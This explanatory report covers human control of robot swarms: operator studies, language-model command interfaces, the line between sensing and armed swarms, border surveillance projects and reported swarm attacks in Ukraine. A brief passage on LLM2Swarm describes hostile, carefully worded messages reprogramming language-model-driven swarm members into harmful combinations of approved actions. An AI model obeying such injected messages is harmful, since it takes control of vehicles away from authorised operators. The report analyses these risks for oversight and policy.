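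In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square. The field held 40 targets, and at least six robots had to detect a target at once for it to count as found, so a scattered swarm found little. When a person ordered a new heading, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours. The robots could sense only neighbours within 4 metres, so they usually needed more than one round to agree, and every new heading introduced new errors.

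Each person tried three conditions:

| Condition | Average number of orders | Average targets found | Connectivity of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.084 |
| 10-second delay each way | 17.8 | 16.7 | 0.111 |
| Same delay, with predicted positions shown | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

The delay made people wait to see what an order had done, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. The result shows that waiting helped cohesion, but not that it helped the mission, because people with delayed information still found fewer targets. Predicting the robots' positions recovered about two thirds of that loss.

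The effect also has a mathematical basis. Let T(t) be the time at which a swarm reaches a new goal if the order arrives at time t. If T(t) is smaller than T(0) for some later t, waiting gets the swarm there sooner. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to give the order. People have a limited ability to estimate this moment, but Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015) that they can learn to come close to it. Displays that show the members' progress towards agreement can help.

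*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last order, the accuracy of its direction and how well it holds together. A display could use this estimate to advise the operator to wait, but it should not delay a stop order, because the operator may not have time to let the swarm settle.

### Where a person improves the result

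In studies with HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm), a simulator from the University of Southampton, people do work that suits them better. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes five drones searching for casualties at 12 possible locations. Software sends the drones out, and the picture of each location sharpens as a drone approaches. If a person recognises early that the picture shows no casualty, the drone can skip the rest of the trip. The researchers expected a person and a swarm together to do better than the swarm alone, but published no scores.

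In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) used HARIS to test how much operators benefit from better pictures. They split 120 participants into two groups and gave each person two eight-minute scenarios in which to find and classify 20 possible casualties. The drones did no image recognition, so participants made every judgement themselves. One group saw only blurred pictures, while the other could request a sharper one, which a drone then had to fly out from its base to take.

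| | Blurred pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Casualties wrongly dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |

The researchers concluded that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Their combined score gave speed twice the weight of accuracy, and the sharper pictures took longer. A rescue service that cared most about not wrongly dismissing casualties would weigh the results differently. However, the group with sharper pictures did not identify a significantly larger share of the casualties in the area, because it got through fewer pictures. Of its 49 wrong dismissals, 31 came after someone had asked for a sharper picture, so a better picture didn't settle every case, though people probably asked about the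 hardest ones.

Another HARIS experiment gave people a forecast of when they would finish their task. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024), Abioye, Hunt and colleagues had 60 people use between four and ten drones to make 40 deliveries within six minutes and a budget of £2,000. Extra drones saved time but cost money. Each person did the task once with the forecast on the screen and once without. The forecast was the time by which the software calculated they had a 99% chance of finishing.

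With the forecast, people completed 39.55 deliveries on average instead of 38.80, and took 314 seconds instead of 329. Their workload ratings barely differed. Without the forecast, they tended to start with fewer drones and add more towards the end, perhaps because they realised too late that they might not finish. The gain was small, partly because most people nearly finished anyway. The researchers did not test what happens when the forecast is wrong. *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 180 people, again found better performance without a significant increase in workload.

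These experiments compare people who had more information with people who had less. They show that a better interface improves what a person contributes, but they don't show how much worse the swarm would perform without human involvement.

### What a summary can hide

A common model divides *situation awareness* into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. An operator might notice three aircraft circling over a ridge, understand that they have lost their link, and predict that they will soon fly home and leave the north side unwatched.

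Researchers can measure an operator's awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to mark hazards that would disable robots searching for a target, and answered questions about all three levels of awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), which used the same kind of task, found that better awareness helped get the robots closer to the target.

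Nobody can follow every member of a large swarm, so a display has to summarise. In *Designing a user-centered interaction interface for human–swarm teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran a study with 100 people to test ways of displaying a swarm. According to Abioye and colleagues, people preferred heatmaps, which colour the map to show what the swarm is doing overall, for larger swarms, urgent tasks and checking progress. They preferred to see individual drones when looking for faults.

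Suppose ten drones each estimate the probability that a vehicle is an army truck, and the operator's screen shows the average, 80%. All ten estimates may be 80%, or eight may be 100% and two 0% because only those two drones can detect the red cross on the vehicle's far side. The operator needs to see this disagreement as well as the average. If the drones have already averaged their estimates with each other, as in the earlier example of consensus averaging, each will report 80% and no display can recover the disagreement. The designer therefore has to decide which information the drones must preserve before deciding how to display it.

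A summary can also hide missing members. If a heatmap keeps colouring an area after the drone watching it drops out, the operator will think the area is still being watched. Showing the age of each observation, as INTERACT's proposed map does, would help, as would listing the members that have stopped reporting.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a November report on people working with swarms, argues that meaningful control requires more than having a human in the loop. It depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can contest and override decisions, and how their organisation judges the choices they make. The report leaves open how to present confidence scores so that they support human judgement instead of replacing it.

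### Too much trust, or too little

Operators may miss a swarm's mistakes if they trust it too much, or waste time redoing its work if they trust it too little. Hussein and Abbass describe an experiment in which people followed a robot during an emergency evacuation even when it took a roundabout route to the exit. Patriot missile crews likewise relied on a wrong classification when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

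Operators' trust in a swarm can rise without the swarm performing better. In the HARIS casualty search, people who could request sharper pictures trusted the swarm more and rated its performance at 74, compared with 69 without that option. The increase was partly justified because they classified more pictures correctly, but the drones were no better at searching.

Abioye and colleagues cite warnings that very reliable machines make people complacent and less able to detect and fix errors. Hussein and Abbass add that too little work can leave a person "out of the loop", more an observer than a supervisor. They cite a study in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as autonomy increased.

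One remedy is to vary how much the swarm does on its own. Deciding when to change this adds to the operator's workload, but if software decides, the operator loses authority over what to delegate. Hussein and Abbass favour sharing the decision, for example by letting software take over only when time is very short. That would reduce workload when it is highest, but the operator would need to know when software has taken control of part of the swarm.

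### From a sentence to a plan

Language models can turn an ordinary sentence into instructions for a swarm, which is what the Pentagon wants from its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), software first translates a spoken or typed order into English, and a safety filter rejects orders it classes as dangerous or irrelevant. A language model then arranges actions from an approved list into a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan such as "search until you detect the target, then approach it". Finally, an ordinary program checks the plan and blocks it if it is badly formed or contains an action that isn't on the list.

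The best model that Majeed and Majid tested produced no valid plans for 50 test orders when it had no examples to copy. After training on 2,063 artificial examples, 72% of its plans were valid, and adding two examples to each request raised this to 98%. A rejected plan does nothing, which is usually safer than doing the wrong thing. But a plan can pass every check and still not be what the operator meant. Majeed and Majid warn that their other scores, which compare the text of a plan with a reference, can't establish that the meaning is right either. They tested the plans only in a simulator and did not measure the safety filter's accuracy separately.

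Meaning can get lost at several points. Take the order "watch the bridge until dawn and tell me if anyone crosses". Speech recognition may mishear a word. If there are two bridges, the model may pick the wrong one. "Anyone" may or may not include people in vehicles. If the list of approved actions doesn't include working in shifts, all the aircraft may take off at once and run out of power long before dawn.

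In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a check on the order of steps. They write the mission's rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements such as "put out the fire before moving the casualty". A language model proposes the steps for each task within those rules, other software assigns the steps to robots, and a person can confirm or correct the plan. In one simulated gas fire, the first choice was to use a metal mesh. When an aircraft had not found one after two minutes, the system switched to water, found a source within 35 seconds and sent a ground vehicle to collect the water.

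In a simulated chemical plant, one operator used the system with 40 robots of five types. In one 11-minute mission, it divided 41 tasks into 155 steps without breaking any rule about their order. In a separate comparison, it completed 96% of tasks, against 76% for the best existing method. It also reduced the operator's interventions by 77%. Chen and colleagues report similar results with a mixed fleet of real robots, which makes this one of the better-tested proposals.

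They describe the operator's involvement as "sparse", yet the operator used the interface 140 times in the 11-minute mission, or about once every five seconds, mostly to identify or verify things the robots had detected. The logic can guarantee that robots deal with a fire before a casualty, but not that what a camera has labelled as a fire is one.

*Read-back* helps catch misunderstandings before any vehicle moves. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions for the same reason. Repeating the operator's words shows only that the software received them, so a useful read-back describes the plan: "Two aircraft at a time over the north bridge until 06:00, reporting people on foot and ignoring vehicles." An operator who meant the south bridge can then see the mistake. The description should come from the plan the vehicles will run. If a language model writes it from the order instead,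 the read-back may be correct even though the plan is wrong.

Every request for confirmation interrupts the operator, and if requests come too often, the operator may start approving them without reading. It makes sense for the system to ask when an order is ambiguous or the result would be hard to undo, and to let routine changes go ahead.

Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose to reduce ambiguity by having the operator select drones on a screen before giving them a spoken or typed order. The software would then produce a checked list of commands, and the drones would acknowledge them by radio. An acknowledgement would show that a command arrived, but not that it was the right one. They present no test results for the design.

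Other systems have had limited tests. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) reports high user satisfaction with a system that accepts text, voice or direct control, but calls its evaluation preliminary. In the *Auto-HSI* (2026) prototype, users demonstrate a hand gesture and describe what it should make the swarm do, and a language model writes the code. Personal gestures may be easy to remember, but they could be risky when a second operator takes over. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robotics backgrounds watched clips of tasks, which is much easier than supervising a mission. One group preferred the language-model system to a conventional alternative in three categories of task, though delays made it less appealing for complex tasks.

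Language models also bring new weaknesses. *LLM2Swarm* (2024) warns that their answers are partly random, so the swarm is not guaranteed to behave as intended. It also asks whether a user, or even another robot, could reprogram members of a swarm with carefully worded messages. Checking plans against a list of approved actions limits the damage, but a hostile message could still lead the swarm to use those actions in harmful combinations.

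*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) lets an operator start a reconnaissance mission with one sentence. The drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, but the developers have not yet flown the system on real drones or tested it with users. Their planned user study will measure how well people detect errors, which matters a great deal because the interface relies on the operator to notice misinterpreted instructions.

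## What separates a sensing swarm from an armed one?

A misunderstood order usually costs a sensing swarm a wasted flight. The same mistake by an armed swarm can kill someone, even if both run the same planning software. Both kinds of swarm go through the same six steps, and the first five can use much of the same code:

| Step | What both swarms do | What changes if the swarm can attack |
|---|---|---|
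| Detect | Notice that something is there | Very little |
| Track | Estimate where it is and where it is heading | The position must be fresh and precise enough to spare people nearby |
| Identify | Label it, for example as a truck or a person | The label must separate lawful targets from civilians and from soldiers who are surrendering |
| Rank | Choose what deserves attention first | A high rank can become a reason to attack |
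| Assign | Match a vehicle to the target | The choice must account for harm to anyone close by |
| Act | Go and look | Use force, which nobody can undo |

EuroSWARM's allocation method scores how well each camera suits each target, and the same arithmetic could allocate weapons. But neither those scores nor EuroSWARM's threat scores account for people standing beside the target, because a camera pointed at them does them little harm.

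In *Automation vs autonomy*, a sponsored interview in Breaking Defense, Ben Wolff, chief executive of the swarm-software company Palladyne AI, describes an armed drone following a car when someone gets out and runs. If that person meets criteria set beforehand, the drone follows them instead of the car and prompts the operator to choose whether to attack or just observe. The operator makes the final decision, but the software has already selected the person. An unarmed drone could run the same software up to that prompt.

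Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, conclude in *Defining Autonomy* that such software should itself count as a weapon system. Their proposed definition covers any agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. This makes sense, because a regulator who inspects only the munition would miss the computer that picked its target. Bondar and Mande also want the rules to cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader. A camera drone would qualify if an officer later used its video to plan an attack, so hardly any military swarms would still count as sensing-only.

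### What a weapon changes

A guard can send a camera to a doubtful target to find out what it is. If a deer set off the alarm, the guard learns that and the aircraft returns. An operator has to be confident of what the target is before attacking it, and a mistaken attack may destroy the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

How confident operators can be in an alert depends partly on how rare real targets are. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camp in a month, ten of them are attackers, and software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag nine or ten attackers and about 50 harmless people, so roughly five alerts in six will be false. A sensing swarm that sends a drone to check each alert will waste fewer than two flights a day, which guards could probably tolerate. An armed swarm that attacked on the same alerts would attack about 50 harmless people that month.

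Commanders must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, a duty known as proportionality. Asia Times describes this as a judgement that depends on context. A swarm can supply relevant facts, such as the number of people in a courtyard, but it can't measure what a particular military gain is worth.

An armed swarm also needs more demanding testing. If software makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 error-free trials. A sensing swarm can build up that many in ordinary use because its mistakes do limited damage. Developers can test an armed swarm's recognition in the same way with no weapons fitted, but the results apply only to conditions like those of the trials. Developers also need to test the weapons, the stop order, and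 rare situations such as a soldier surrendering.

Sensing and armed swarms also differ in who may give the order. A guard can usually send a camera to check an alarm without asking anyone, but an order to use force must come from someone whom the chain of command has authorised and who will answer for the result. INTERACT's proposed record covers who controls a vehicle and who may view its data. For an armed swarm, it would also need to show who may authorise force, so that an operator who borrows an aircraft's camera does not also gain control of its weapon.

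### Finding targets for somebody else's guns

An unarmed swarm can still carry out most of an attack. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines reports from reconnaissance drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and links to the Polish artillery system TOPAZ. Bondar and Mande want American forces to have software that would let an Army surveillance drone direct a Navy munition that is closer to the target. The drone's operator might never have trained with the people who launch the munition, and might not know what they will do with the report.

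Location reports also go out of date quickly. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 83 metres in a minute, so a report accurate to within a metre can soon point to an empty field or a different person. The report needs to include the time of the observation and the likely error. It should also include any disagreement among the sensors, because an artillery crew that receives only a map reference and the word "truck" can't know that two of the ten drones watching the truck detected a red cross.

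Defenders of the sensing-only label can point out that a human still decides whether to fire. This is a real safeguard if the person has time to ask for another look and is free to refuse, but a much weaker one if the crew fires whenever it receives a location. Either way, when a sensing swarm's reports go to a weapon, its mistakes have the same consequences as an armed swarm's, so its identification software should meet the same standard.

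### Swarms that can change payload

In April 2026 the US Air Force asked small companies for a cheap aircraft that could fly in electronic-warfare swarms. Sweetspot's *Low-Cost Modular Payload Vehicle for Agile Electronic Warfare Swarms* (2026) lists a standard interface for swapping payloads and a capacity of at least 5 pounds (2.3 kg). Verbruggen lists a similar ten-country project in Europe for a modular ground vehicle that could carry different payloads on different missions.

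A standard interface is weak evidence that the buyer wants weapons, because it also makes replacing an old camera cheaper. Jamming equipment would be harder to classify under a rule with only two categories, "sensing" and "armed". It destroys nothing directly, but it could cut off an ambulance crew's radio or bring down a drone above a crowd.

A drone's payload can change over its life. The United States flew the Predator for reconnaissance during the Balkan wars of the 1990s and armed it later. A course by EUNPDC, the EU's network of disarmament research institutes, attributes the rise of drone warfare largely to politics, above all the decision after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to target particular individuals, which the technology made possible. The same model can also serve in both roles at once. The Pulitzer Center notes that Israel has used the Hermes 900 over Gaza since 2014,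 while the EU has used it for unarmed patrols at sea.

### Guarding a base

CURTAIN CALL, a US Africa Command project, links sensors around a base to a separate group of interceptors. Cameras and other sensors detect an approaching drone and alert an operator, who can launch a "curtain" of defensive drones. Weiler (2026), in *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test*, reports that the system tracked coordinated threats in a test that ended on 1 May, and that the swarm launched after the operator approved the engagement. Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With 'Zone Defense' Concept For Countering Drones* describes nine interceptors in a three-by-three pattern. The command did not publish a confirmed number of interceptions (DroneXL, 2026), so the test is better evidence that the system can track threats and launch interceptors than that it can stop an attack.

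An interceptor's target normally has nobody aboard, so a mistake is less serious than an attack on a person. It can still be serious if the interceptor hits a crewed aircraft or wreckage falls on someone. Keeping interceptors separate from sensors helps oversight, because a launch marks the moment when watching turns into using force. If patrol drones could also intercept, they might make that change just by switching modes in flight.

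The US Air Force may be heading towards this second arrangement. Defense News' *US Air Force seeks rapidly deployable drone swarms for base security* (2026) describes a September request for swarms that cargo planes could carry to a base or release in the air. Companies had until 21 October to reply. The Air Force considered the basic technology proven, so the winners skip the usual feasibility phase and go straight to demonstrations.

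The requirements that Defense News quotes clearly include sensing. Companies must show that the swarm can "monitor and defend a designated perimeter using onboard visual and thermal sensors", and the same software must take the drones from release into a "perimeter defense monitoring route". The quoted passages contain no mention of an interceptor, weapon or jammer, or of who would approve an interception, although the words "defend" and "self-protection" suggest more than sensing.

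The Air Force was more explicit in March 2026, when its laboratory for defending bases published one request for ways to spot small drones and another for ways to destroy them, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The second request lists "drone on drone autonomous kinetic interceptors" among the technologies wanted. The September request is therefore best read as a requirement for sensing, with interception optional. A company could answer it with cameras and an alarm, or with drones that ram intruders. The contracts should specify which, because the two need different tests and different rules about who gives the order.

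### ROBORDER and the border

The September request also suggests using the swarm for "persistent, autonomous border surveillance". The EU had already contributed about €8 million to ROBORDER, an €8.9 million research project on this. The project's partners included police forces, border guards, companies, universities and the Greek defence ministry.

The developers planned a mixed swarm that would find people and vehicles near a border and alert the police. The Intercept (2019) reports that receivers on the vehicles would pick up mobile-phone signals to locate people, while cameras looked for humans, guns and vehicles. ROBORDER's website named seven countries for the trials. According to the project's final account by Vrochidis, Kompatsiaris and colleagues (2021), in *Public Final Activity Report*, they took place in four:

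| Place and date | Unmanned vehicles | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, November 2020 | One aircraft, one underwater vehicle | Pollution at sea |
| Bulgaria, June 2021 | Three aircraft, one ground robot | Land crossings, smuggling and jamming |
| Greece, week of 28 June 2021 | One aircraft, one surface vessel | Sea crossings and drug trafficking |
| Italy | None | Finding boats with a radar network |

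The land scenarios included a group of ten "trespassers" that split into two groups of five, a van crossing the border, and an attack on the swarm's satellite navigation and radio links. None of the listed scenarios involved somebody who needed rescue or wanted to claim asylum. Thirteen people completed the operator training, which ended with a test of about 30 questions. No trial used more than four vehicles, so the project provided little evidence about running a large swarm.

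Official accounts of the results conflict. Vrochidis and colleagues wrote that the demonstrations met all expectations, and *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, states that they validated both prototypes. But AlgorithmWatch's *ROBORDER* quotes a consolidated report, disclosed after a request for documents, which found that the demonstrations "fall short of achieving their intended outcome" of validating the platform. The consolidated report is more believable, because it also predicted that the partners would seek more public research money instead of bringing a product to market.

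AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, also obtained the external ethics adviser's criticism of the project. The partners had said they would collect no personal data, yet their consent forms covered videos and images of participants. The adviser wanted them to explain any automated decisions or profiling to the operator and the people whose data they used. Officials blacked out so much of the ethics files that outsiders can't tell how far the partners followed this advice. Vrochidis and colleagues add that the project kept a low profile after bad press, in line with European Commission guidance. That may have protected it from misunderstanding, but it also made the privacy objections harder to answer.

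The technical manager, Kostas Ioannidis, told The Intercept that the system would not recognise faces and would identify an object only as human. He acknowledged that someone could add face recognition later. He said the robots had no authority to act against anyone and were "just monitoring and giving alerts". But Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, said arming them would be "too tempting" for governments during a mass migration. Hannah Couchman of the British rights group Liberty asked whether anyone should use the technology at all.

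Sharkey's warning is a prediction, and the trials included no weapons. The treatment of migrants raises a more immediate objection because unarmed surveillance can already affect it. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024) discusses a Human Rights Watch report on Frontex, the EU's border agency, which uses drones over the Mediterranean and passes information to the Libyan coast guard, who can then intercept migrants and take them back to Libya. CORDIS lists better search and rescue among ROBORDER's expected benefits, and the same sighting of a boat could help with that if it were sent to a rescue ship. As with artillery, the harm depends heavily on who receives the location and what they do with it.

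### Is "sensing-only" a stable category?

There is a good practical case for lighter rules for sensing swarms, provided that they keep their purpose. A search team looking for flood survivors should not have to pass the tests for a weapon, and most of a camera swarm's mistakes are easy to correct. But a swarm's purpose can change. AlgorithmWatch reports that a Greek border project called REACTION used ROBORDER's results, and that the Greek authorities expect eventually to extend these technologies to all the unmanned aircraft of their security and armed forces. ROBORDER's own ethics adviser had found military potential in the technology but no military activity in the project. Both findings could be true in 2019, but the lack of military activity in the project did not rule out military use by others later.

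A software update or a new payload could plausibly turn sensing drones into armed ones, but it would not supply tested identification, trained operators or a commander with authority to use force. Sweden's defence minister said more or less that the update or payload is the only difference between the two kinds of swarm when he presented his country's drones. A careful army would need much longer to provide the other three things than to change the equipment. The short technical distance is still a reason for concern, because an army that is careless or losing a war might skip them.

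"Sensing-only" therefore better describes how a swarm is used than what type of machine it is. Lighter rules could apply to a stated combination of payload, purpose and data recipients, and lapse if any of these changed. A flood-rescue swarm would be under the lighter rules while it reported to rescuers, but would lose that status if an army connected it to an artillery network, even if the aircraft stayed the same.

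### How outsiders could check

Hardware is the easiest thing to inspect. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings are visible from outside. Inspecting for these works well for large aircraft but less well for small drones with a general-purpose payload interface, because a fitting that holds a camera may later hold a weapon. A buyer who wanted a more convincing limit could choose aircraft with no spare interface and barely enough lift for their sensors, though this would make upgrades harder.

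Software is much harder to check. Altmann expects armed forces to reject inspections of their control programs as too intrusive, and points out that they could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an earlier case of lookalike weapons, the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had an identical first stage although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by physical measurements, but two swarms that differ only in their code have no comparable difference to measure.

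Putting sensors and weapons on separate networks would stop target locations from reaching weapons automatically, and an inspector could check for a connection between the networks. Somebody could still read a location out over the radio, so a sensing swarm could still be used to direct an attack, but more slowly and with a person involved.

Altmann's solution, designed for a ban on weapons that attack without human control, is to check records afterwards. The control station and the weapon would each record every attack, and the state would keep the recordings. A computer would also calculate a *hash* of each recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording and that can't be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors would at first collect only the codes. Months later, when the recordings had lost their military value, inspectors could ask for some of them and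 check that they still produced the same codes.

A sensing swarm could keep similar records of its payloads, the locations it reported and who received them. Matching codes would prove that nobody had changed a record since its code was made, but not that the record was complete. An owner could leave a link to an artillery unit out of the record, and Altmann accepts that cheating needs systematic study. Kallenborn (2025) proposes using drone forensics to check after the fact whether states have broken restrictions on autonomous weapons. For example, wreckage with a weapon fitting could show that a payload record was false.

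Procurement terms could make these checks compulsory. A contract might list the permitted payloads and recipients, require the records, and make any change subject to new tests and approval. EuroSWARM's call for proposals set limits of this kind, but conditions on research do not automatically bind whoever buys the result. A spokesperson for ROBORDER's funding programme told The Intercept that its EU backers could not control where or how people eventually used the technology. The terms would have a lasting effect only if they were part of the licence and passed to every later buyer.

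## What have armed swarms done so far?

Ukraine has reportedly attacked Russian positions with small swarms, usually of three drones and at most eight, after a person chose the target or the area to search. Most public evidence about armed swarm attacks comes from the companies that make the software, a few soldiers, and the journalists who interview them, because outsiders can rarely inspect the swarms' records. Reports of larger swarms in combat are unconfirmed or concern drones that did not coordinate with each other.

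| Case | Vehicles | What they coordinated | Who chose the target | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat: Ukraine, Swarmer's software, since 2024 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Route, order and timing of bombing | An operator | A Ukrainian officer and the company |
| Combat: Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, about mid-2024 | 10 | Not described | The drones' software | One drone developer |
| Combat: Gaza, May 2021 | Unclear | Search for fighters | Unclear | Press reports |
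| Combat: Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | 117 | Apparently nothing in flight | Planners, beforehand | Ukraine and outside analysts |
| Demonstration: Florida, January 2026 | 3 | Formation and spacing | An operator | The company, with Pentagon video |
| Demonstration: Maryland, reported August 2026 | 5 | Formation | An operator | A journalist who watched |
| Demonstration: Sweden, January 2026 | 1 | Nothing | The drone's software, within limits people set | Press reports |

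### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

The best-documented combat use involves software from the company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) drew on interviews with a senior Ukrainian officer and Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko. In extracts posted on Slashdot, a technology news site, the officer describes a common operation against a Russian trench, using one reconnaissance drone and two that carry small bombs. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software determines which bomber attacks first and when.

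*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report, adds that the software times each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, its battery level and its remaining bombs. A bomber may carry up to 25 bombs. The attacks continue until the software detects that the target has been destroyed. The drones avoid collisions but navigate separately so that they don't present one large target. They cannot dodge incoming fire.

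It is less clear how much the operator has seen when the attack begins. In the Slashdot extracts, the command to engage could be a standing order, given before the drones have found anything. The software would then determine what counts as an enemy position. But *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, which would mean a person looks at each target first. Kupriienko's summary, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", fits both accounts.

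The operator can also abort a mission, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to make interference harder. An abort order might therefore wait almost a minute, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover almost 900 metres.

The officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, typically with three drones, and that others had used it with as many as eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested it with up to 25. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

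Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, reports that a planner, a navigator and an operator can do work that conventionally takes nine operators. This is a large saving, but a typical mission uses three drones, so it still needs one crew member per drone. The ratio improves only if the same three people can run larger groups, which might include eight drones. But larger groups can strain the network, which the drones overloaded at one stage by exchanging too much information. Drones with the software also cost more, which could limit how many the army buys.

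### The dispute over scale

Fink and Westlake (2026) wrote in *NATO Drones* in September that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They develop such systems, so this is a company's figure for its own product. Two months earlier, Tollast wrote for RUSI that swarms had not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

Part of the disagreement comes from how "swarm" is defined. Tollast reserves the word for groups with collective intelligence, and a Ukrainian specialist described a combat swarm to him as "the holy grail". He would label three drones that divide up a bombing run for one operator "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", but under the broader definition they are a swarm.

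Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov, takes a position between the two. Veselov accepts that Swarmer's system shows elements of real swarm behaviour, because the drones can divide up roles, adjust their routes and react to losses without a separate human command for each decision. But he considers groups of three, eight or even 25 drones to be tactical, and concludes that neither side has yet reached swarm warfare at scale.

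"Scale" is ambiguous too, since it can mean how often an army uses swarms or how many drones fly in each. Swarmer and Veselov would both be right if each of the 100,000 missions had used three drones, because small swarms would then be routine and large ones still absent.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the company's figure. Swarmer was already reporting more than 100,000 missions in February 2026, about 22 months after the first combat use, or roughly 150 a day. The officer's unit had used the software a little over 100 times by September 2025, so it would take almost 1,000 units with a similar record to reach the total. Counting each drone's flight as a mission would reduce that to about 330 units, which is still a lot for a new and relatively expensive product. The figure most likely includes many flights in which the software helped a single drone. "More than 100,000" was repeated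 in September, which doesn't show whether use had grown since February.

An announcement in November fits better with limited use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes group control as a new technology that the ministry is still working to scale up. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator controls them all from one screen, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control in the final minutes. The 108th battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, was among the first to use group control systematically to carry cargo, and its deliveries doubled within a month. The ministry did not say how many deliveries the battalion made before, so the absolute increase is unknown.

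These flights are unarmed, and a unit that bombs trenches may be further ahead than one that delivers supplies. Still, it would be odd for an army that had already carried out tens of thousands of swarm attacks to present group control of cargo drones as news. Swarmer could settle much of the argument by publishing monthly counts of missions in which two or more drones exchanged tasks.

### Large attacks that were not swarms

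Russia regularly sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at Ukraine in one night. Veselov argues that these raids, which reports often call swarms, are not swarms. The raids mix armed drones with decoys and vary their routes and heights so that defenders run short of time and ammunition. Each drone generally follows the route that planners gave it, and there is no public evidence that Shaheds redistribute targets when some are lost. Some decoys may relay communications for the others, which could be a step towards coordination. Tollast adds that raids by hundreds of drones appear less efficient than smaller ones because Russia lacks software to plan them.

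Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, which it had secretly placed inside Russia, to attack Russian bomber bases thousands of kilometres from territory it controlled. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like" and the drones partially autonomous, because they used autopilot and machine-vision software. Veselov argues that the drones did not act as a collective and that the attack succeeded because of 18 months of preparation, including deception, transport and the choice of targets.

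Veselov has the better argument about the label "swarm". Autopilot software can help 117 drones fly without helping them cooperate, and neither writer describes one drone taking over another's target. Before launch, planners had already done the work that a swarm's software would do in flight.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) opens with the Spiderweb attack to explain why that year's Army Warfighting Experiment, with Australian and American troops, concentrated on drone swarms. The attack is good evidence that cheap drones and careful planning can work, but it provides little evidence on whether drones that coordinate with each other would have done better.

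### Combat reports that are harder to check

Israel may have used an armed swarm before Ukraine did. New Scientist reported in mid-2021 that the Israeli military had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza that May to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters. It remains unclear how many drones flew together, which decisions they made collectively and whether a person approved each attack. Analysts consulted by The Wall Street Journal described Ukraine's attacks as the first known *routine* use of swarms in combat, which does not rule out an earlier Israeli case.

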